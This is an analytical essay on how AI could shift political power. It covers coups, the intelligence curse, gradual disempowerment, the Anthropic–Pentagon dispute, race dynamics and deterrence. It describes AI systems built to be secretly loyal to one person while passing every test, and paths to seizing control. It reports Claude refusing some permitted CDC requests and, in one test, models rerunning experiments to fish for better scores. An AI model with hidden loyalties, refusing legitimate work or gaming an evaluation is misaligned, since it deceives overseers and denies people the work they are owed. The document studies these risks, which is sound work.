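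The researchers could not observe why a police force signed a contract, so they treated a purchase as political if it followed above-median unrest. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. The records of unrest come from GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports, so if censorship tightened as the cameras arrived, some of the apparent calm could be unrest that went unreported. The data end before language models could read messages on a large scale. Elsewhere, courts may restrict how the police use such tools, and suppliers may try to impose their own limits, as Anthropic did over surveillance of Americans in its dispute with the Pentagon.

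### Rulers and the people who can refuse

Chinese police forces that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. An ordinary employer would see this as a saving, but for a ruler it also means depending on fewer people.

Nobody can police, tax and administer a country alone. It takes soldiers who are willing to shoot, officials who process the orders, and workers who produce something to tax. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist, which is also one reason for keeping people in charge of weapons.

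Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If software that always obeys replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to about 59 per cent. Real officers do not decide independently, because they watch one another, and if everyone believes a plot has already succeeded, that belief can make it succeed.

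Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how someone might exploit this deliberately. A president could insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable but would include obeying illegal orders. The head of an AI company could use a method that is harder to detect, replacing his engineers with AI systems that obey him and telling them to build a next generation that is secretly loyal to him. Those new systems could then help design army robots that pass every test but follow him when he orders a coup. Today he would need skilled people to do this work, and one of them might reveal the plan.

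A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to hack the army's systems or design its own weapons. It would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough in past coups when they could keep the others from intervening. All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers.

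Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on money. Suppose a government spends $50,000 to educate someone, who then earns an extra $10,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $120,000. If AI does that job instead, the government gets nothing back from the worker, and may prefer to spend the $50,000 on electricity for data centres.

Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people because they do not depend on taxing them. But resource income alone does not determine how rulers treat their people. The Intelligence Curse compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 a head from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths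 fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that Oman's rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and bought support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would have this effect on a government with advanced AI, which could detect nearly every threat and use drones against an uprising. The Chinese evidence gives some support to their claim about detecting threats.

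*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power to AI even if nobody plots to seize it and no government is greedy. Economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. If firms hand more work and decisions to AI because those that refuse lose customers, workers would have less money to spend and less bargaining power. The successful firms would use their profits to lobby against limits on AI, and a government that depends on their taxes would have less reason to listen to voters. People might stay comfortable for a long time while losing their say, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems use more profitably.

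Three accounts of how AI becomes political power could all describe the same country in 2045, where AI companies pay most of the taxes and elections change very little. In Forethought's account, somebody seized control on purpose. In Drago and Laine's, officials and executives pursued their own interests and no longer gained anything by looking after everyone else. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, thousands of people made sensible decisions to save money or keep up with a competitor, and perhaps nobody is in charge any more. The remedies differ too. An audit might expose a hidden loyalty in a military robot, but it would not change where the government gets its revenue.

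### What stands in the way

Armed forces are still far from operating without people. American staff selected the targets in Iran, and people still launch Ukraine's drones and usually choose what they attack. Forethought argues that partial automation might be enough, and that the threat of war could push armies to deploy systems before checking them properly. Partial automation does seem enough to seize a capital, but drones can't run a ministry, and holding a country through a general strike is much harder unless AI can also do the strikers' jobs.

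Rival institutions such as courts, legislatures, regional governments and the press can also resist someone who tries to take over, and coups are rare in mature democracies partly because each soldier expects the others to stay loyal. But these institutions consist of people too. If a president's own AI systems did most of an electoral commission's work, the commission would be a much weaker check.

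Norway is the best-known counterexample to the resource curse. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. Norway may not be the only exception. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine accept this evidence but think few countries could rely on good government to avoid the curse, because few are as well run as Norway.

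People who expect citizens to lose political influence once AI replaces their labor may underrate the vote. Many democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly no longer work and are unlikely to revolt, because pensioners turn out at elections. But pensioners have children who work, and no democracy has yet had to function with hardly anyone working.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on different grounds, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. If mass unemployment brought riots or a collapse in spending, investment in AI might well stop before people had lost all influence.

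Competition between AI suppliers should make a coup harder. If an army buys from several companies, a hidden loyalty in one company's models affects only part of the army, and the other companies' models can help look for it. For similar reasons, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. In April 2025 Forethought expected the number of leading developers to shrink, and noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped one difficult science benchmark. But competition has remained strong so far, and Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 rival American ones on important tests. Competition offers less protection if a government can give orders to every supplier, or if one developer pulls far ahead by automating its own research.

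Competition is one of the main causes of gradual disempowerment, so more competition would not help prevent it. A firm that keeps people involved in its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, even if there are many AI suppliers. Breaking up a dominant AI company could therefore reduce the risk of a coup but also make it cheaper for other employers to replace their staff with AI.

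## Companies and governments: who decides how AI is used

Governments funded much of the research behind nuclear power, space flight and the internet, but private companies fund most advanced AI. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the federal one excludes military research and private investment also pays for things like offices and sales staff. Even so, OpenAI researchers thought it plausible in February 2026 that companies were spending more on advanced AI than almost any country's budget for military research.

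Governments therefore depend on companies for the best models and for knowledge of what those models can do. A developer has its own test results, records of what went wrong in training, and models that nobody outside the company has used. In September 2026, a group of organisations including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained to American senators that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

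### What each side can do

A company can restrict customers through its terms of use, refuse to sell to them, or train its models to turn down certain requests. It can also lobby, and legislators may need its engineers to explain how the technology works.

A government can award or cancel contracts, require licences, restrict exports and ban its own agencies from buying a product. In the United States, the president can also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies supply what national defence requires. No company has formal powers this strong, but a government that uses the harshest of them may lose the product it wanted and frighten other suppliers.

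### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal court ruling from the Northern District of California, recounts this history. The terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

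That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the Pentagon needs a product that the first implies is too dangerous to use.

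Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The ban on commercial activity threatened Anthropic far more than losing a contract worth at most $100 million a year. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, would have had to stop using Claude even to write payroll software. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

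### Two laws and two courts

In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. One is a narrow statute about the Pentagon's supply chain, and the other, passed in 2018, covers procurement across the federal government. Anthropic had to sue twice because, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, challenges to a designation under the first law go to an ordinary federal court, while challenges under the second go directly to the appeals court in Washington.

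In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. The narrow statute concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, and she found no good reason to think Anthropic would do that. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had written that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. But after handing over a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what officials ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

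The government's behaviour also didn't fit its stated fear. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that this violated the company's right to free speech. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from someone else.

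On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that such manipulation requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. They were not reassured by the lack of a remote off switch, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each one through training.

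A model's training can hinder a government's work, even by accident. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem, but a commander in a battle might not have time to wait. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas warned of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

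The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

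The majority's reading could cover almost any AI supplier, because every developer shapes its models through training. In California, the government conceded that Claude is inherently no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque. The judges might distinguish other suppliers on the grounds that they had accepted the contract term, but the designation would then depend on whether a company agrees with the Pentagon, which was Henderson's objection.

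Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the president's side.

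For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and contractors cannot use it on defence contracts. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from Trump's wider ban and from Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company.

### Elected control or a supplier's limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If Anthropic can decide which lawful operations its software supports, it has some control over the armed forces without answering to the public. A government lawyer also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that builds its planning around Claude would then be vulnerable to any new objection from its supplier.

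Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A warship's crew with 27 seconds before a missile hits would not have time to make that call. If Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon had reason to worry about how the exception would work, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

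Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its product fails. A manufacturer can tell an air force not to fly a plane above a certain speed without trying to command the air force. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, a company should be able to turn down work without the government trying to drive away its other customers.

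That argument is less persuasive for surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly on principle. A more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective, so better technology would not remove the objection. The company relied more on a gap in the law. AI can collect and combine information about people on a scale that legislators did not expect when they wrote the existing rules. A search may be lawful only because it once took too many officials to carry out on a whole population. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit in secret programmes, where the government interprets the law and outsiders may never learn how.

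The two positions are closer than the insults suggest. The Pentagon and a supplier can each refuse to do business if they disagree about the supplier's limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon but also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It is harder to settle whether the government may also label such a company a security threat. If it can, companies will have a strong incentive to keep quiet about their doubts.

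### How far a company's limits go

A company's restrictions are a form of human supervision, but they apply to a whole category of use. Anthropic's terms could rule out autonomous weapons, for example, but did not let anyone at the company check a particular target. The restrictions were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might have learned of a violation only through a contractor or a leak.

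Even asking questions can make a government distrust an AI company. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link the operation to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the incident as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

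A government that has several suppliers can also switch to another one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his description is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. Any rival that has since signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon has presumably had to accept "any lawful use", because Hegseth's January order required it.

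This makes refusal by companies a weaker check than refusal by soldiers. A coup may fail if a few of the officers it needs refuse, but a government needs only one capable supplier to agree. If four companies could do the job and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is about 6 per cent (0.5^4). Employees could make refusal more likely. Some OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though their employers were its main competitors.

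Companies that set limits on how governments use AI also don't answer to voters. Anthropic's two limits may be wise, but its managers could drop them without asking voters, as they dropped most of the others during the negotiations. Another company might refuse to supply a war that most citizens support. Legislation would be a firmer basis for such limits because it would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and citizens could vote out the legislators who passed it.

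### Party control in China

In China there is much less doubt about who is in charge. Over the past decade the government has developed military-civil fusion, a policy of quickly moving technology with both civilian and military uses into the armed forces. The Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and directs private companies towards it. Segal considers this stable relationship between the Party and companies one of China's advantages in AI.

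Chinese companies still have interests of their own. They have preferred Nvidia's chips and want users abroad, while the state wants a domestic chip industry and plans to restrict some AI exports. But these disagreements are mostly about business. Anthropic took its dispute over military use to court in California and won, which a Chinese company would struggle to do.

Party control of companies makes it easier for the armed forces to get what those companies build, but it removes one source of resistance to misuse. It may also make the technology less reliable, because engineers who expect trouble for saying no are less likely to tell a general that their product isn't ready.

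The United States could weaken its position by copying this approach. Segal warns that politicising relations with AI companies could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American technology. A foreign government deciding whether to depend on Claude or ChatGPT has reason to ask what the White House can force the supplier to do.

### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate companies that build frontier models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

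| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability when a model harms outsiders through unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

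The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on human supervision. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because a model can do damage before it is released to the public. The government could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, so they would not cover models that appear before then, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately.

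None of the bills has an easy route through Congress. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original FRONTIER Act in July, with Republican and Democratic sponsors. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised version would not, but Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Bills that have not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress. Democrats will control the next one, but their bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

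The White House is acting without a new law. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. A statute would be harder for a president to use selectively, because it could set out what developers must prove and when a court can intervene.

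### Anthropic's critics

Anthropic, which wanted firm limits on the Pentagon's use of AI, has also tried to shape these rules, but the limits it proposed for itself were fairly weak. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

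On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

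Anthropic has long argued that being among the leading AI companies gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to push for better rules. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this, since a company without a valuable model would have had nothing to withhold. But the Pentagon found another supplier within hours, and the draft bill suggests that a company may use its influence to protect its business. The argument also gives Anthropic a reason to keep racing, because it would lose much of that influence if it fell behind.

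## Racing for a decisive lead

Anthropic fears losing influence if it falls behind, and governments have a similar fear. A president who doubts that AI will ever decide a war may still spend heavily on it, because a rival might be more optimistic and turn out to be right.

### The security dilemma

States often arm themselves out of fear and frighten each other by doing so. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Suppose two rivals would each be content with 100 missiles. One builds 50 more in case the other cheats. The other sees the new missiles but doesn't know the motive, so it builds 60 more. Both have spent a lot of money and neither is safer, although neither wanted to attack.

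Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are very hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws can help a state repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which the model is doing. A government may also see a foreign company's work as the work of a rival state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

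### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give a simple mathematical model of a similar problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

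A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.009. It also accepts an extra one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way. They stop cutting at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at 0.9.

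The general result for teams without information is s = µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from this and the model's other formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
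| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others.

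More surprisingly, a race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so a close race is the most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, but acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

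Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. It has one finish line and one winner, while real developers release AI systems every few months and share the market. It has no regulators, courts or customers. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a company whose agent deletes its customers' files will lose sales, so some safety work pays for itself. Teams in the model also know exactly how much risk each cut in precautions adds, whereas real developers disagree widely about this, and the most optimistic one has the least reason to slow down. Finally, the model assumes that information about a rival only changes how much risk a team takes, but a real team may also learn from it how to build a better AI system.

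The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model does show that sensible teams can end up taking risks they would all prefer to avoid.

### How a small lead could grow

The prize in the model is assumed to be enormous. It would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. Patell and Guest define the term more strictly, requiring that the holder can also keep that position indefinitely, and they doubt that any country could achieve such an advantage.

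The usual argument begins with AI that helps to build better AI. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (November 2026) describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if the loop runs without any human intervention.

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both will double their pace of research when they reach a certain level of automation. In the six months between the leader reaching that level and its rival catching up to it, the leader makes as much progress as used to take a year. It is still six months ahead in time, but the gap in capability has doubled. If automation sped up research tenfold, the leader would make five years' worth of progress in those six months. Whether that lead is decisive depends on what a state can do with it in half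 a year.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some of the best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because it might help other developers, so outsiders have to take some of the findings on trust.

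There are at least two other explanations for the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, and doubling both inputs doubles it. Once he accounts for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80 per cent to less than half.

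In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger notes that the pace of OpenAI's progress doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause was a new way of training models to reason. Anthropic's pace also doubled in late 2025, so it may simply have got the same benefit later.

If chips account for much of the speed-up, a country short of chips will struggle to match it. If a training method accounts for it, everyone who learns the method gets the same one-time gain, and the leader's advantage disappears.

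A test in October 2026 suggests that AI can't yet fully automate AI research and development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that already knew the human method came closer but still didn't match it.

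This is compatible with a real speed-up, because much of AI research is writing code and running experiments. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but not on open-ended questions. AI could therefore double a laboratory's pace while people still supply most of the important ideas. Epoch AI's test is also quickly becoming outdated. By early December Anthropic had built three unreleased models, and the November one was well ahead of its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

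The other source of a growing lead is better algorithms. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made a similar point and added that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report only training runs above that size.

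A secret algorithm could widen a lead without more chips. But algorithms are the easiest input to copy or steal, and finding them takes many experiments, which is why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some improvements also work well only in very large training runs, so research might slow down if software improved quickly while the number of chips stayed the same. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but thinks the effect is small.

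### Turning better models into power over rivals

A state with much better models would still have to use them against its rivals to gain a decisive lead. Cyber operations are the fastest route, since they need no new factories. But finding flaws in HAWK and old RSA keys is much easier than disabling a rival's whole armed forces at once, including networks with no outside connection. An attacker would also have to get nearly everything right the first time, because a failed attack reveals which flaws it used.

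New weapons take longer to develop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, but predicts much faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. A missile designed in an afternoon would still need slow physical tests, as a new drug does. Having the weapons may not be enough either. In the war in Iran, the United States struck 13,000 targets without getting everything it wanted.

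Industrial growth is the slowest route to a decisive lead and perhaps the hardest to reverse. If AI makes one economy grow by 30 per cent a year while an equally large rival grows by 3 per cent, the first will be ten times as large after about ten years. That lead would be overwhelming, but the rival would have a decade to copy the technology, find allies or threaten war.

### Why leads erode

Followers can usually reach a given level of capability with much less compute than the leader used. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian research institute, estimates that the compute needed to match a given model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At the lower rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would be a year behind. An older estimate is about threefold a year, which would leave the same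 developer two and a half years behind. Critics say the higher figures depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms.

The leader is harder to imitate if it keeps its best models to itself. A rival can't distil a model it can't query, so it would have to steal the weights or recruit someone who knows how the model was made. Withholding models may therefore protect a lead better than export controls do, but the leader gives up revenue that would pay for the next model.

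Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle to turning a lead into domination. If a rival has 300 warheads that can reach the leader's cities, and the leader's AI can find or shoot down 99 per cent of them, three still arrive. Patell and Guest point out that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would take several demanding technical breakthroughs at once. The leader would also have to be confident in those breakthroughs beforehand, without being able to rehearse a first strike on a real enemy.

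Missile defences, submarines and drone fleets also take years to build, even with perfect designs. Satellites would probably detect much of the construction, and the rival could respond by building more warheads, which is cheaper than intercepting them. For now, the evidence that AI can speed up AI research is fairly strong, but the evidence that a lead of months would let one country dominate the others is weak, though a government might still act out of fear that it would.

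### Mutual assured AI malfunction

That fear is the basis of a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argue that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the cold war's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the world.

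Rivals would watch for huge data centres, which show up in satellite images, and use spies and hackers to find out what the developers were doing. The most alarming sign would be a project to let AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement. Sabotage could begin quietly, with an insider or hacker corrupting a training run so that the model performs worse. If that failed, a state could launch a cyberattack on the power station or cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

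A government has little reason to start such a project if it expects to lose it. Rivals would hold back from attacking as long as nobody started one, because their own data centres are just as fragile and an attack could start a war. To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to say clearly what they would treat as a provocation. They also suggest putting data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

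Many critics doubt that rivals could detect dangerous AI development in time. A missile silo is easy to recognise, but the same data centre can serve chatbots one day and train a self-improving system the next. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, smaller sites become dangerous too. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, draws this conclusion from Anthropic's figures and worries that it undermines any agreement based on monitoring large clusters. One reply there notes that the figures cover most Claude models but not all, so the strongest may well have used more compute.

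It is also unclear what would count as crossing the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a company and a reviewer with access to its internal data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, a foreign intelligence agency can easily misjudge it.

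Sabotage might not work for long either. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places and resume training after an attack, so the saboteur gains only months and risks a war. A state that expects sabotage also has reason to bury its data centres, spread them out and work faster, which would make the race more secretive.

Later in 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that deterrence has never required perfect information or perfectly clear lines, and that a state need only believe its rivals might detect and disrupt its project. They also think the alternatives are worse, because states "cannot trust that rivals won't use" superintelligent AI against them. Nuclear deterrence has survived a good deal of ambiguity, but it threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM would require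 a government to attack a nuclear-armed rival based on a guess about software. Covert tampering is a much more credible threat than bombing. Estimates of how likely preventive war is vary enormously, and Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end.

### Promising not to use a lead

A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. Patell and Guest call this restraint, and they see it as also in the leader's interest, since the leader benefits from not being attacked. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war.

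Such promises are hard to believe because the leading state would have to keep them after it had become far more powerful. Suppose a government expects to gain $10 trillion by exploiting its lead, and breaking its promise would do $500 billion of damage to its reputation. It will make the promise and then break it. Other countries usually punish liars by refusing to deal with them again, but a state that dominates everyone may no longer care. A rival might also trust the current president but not know who the next one will be, or how overwhelming power would change the current one.

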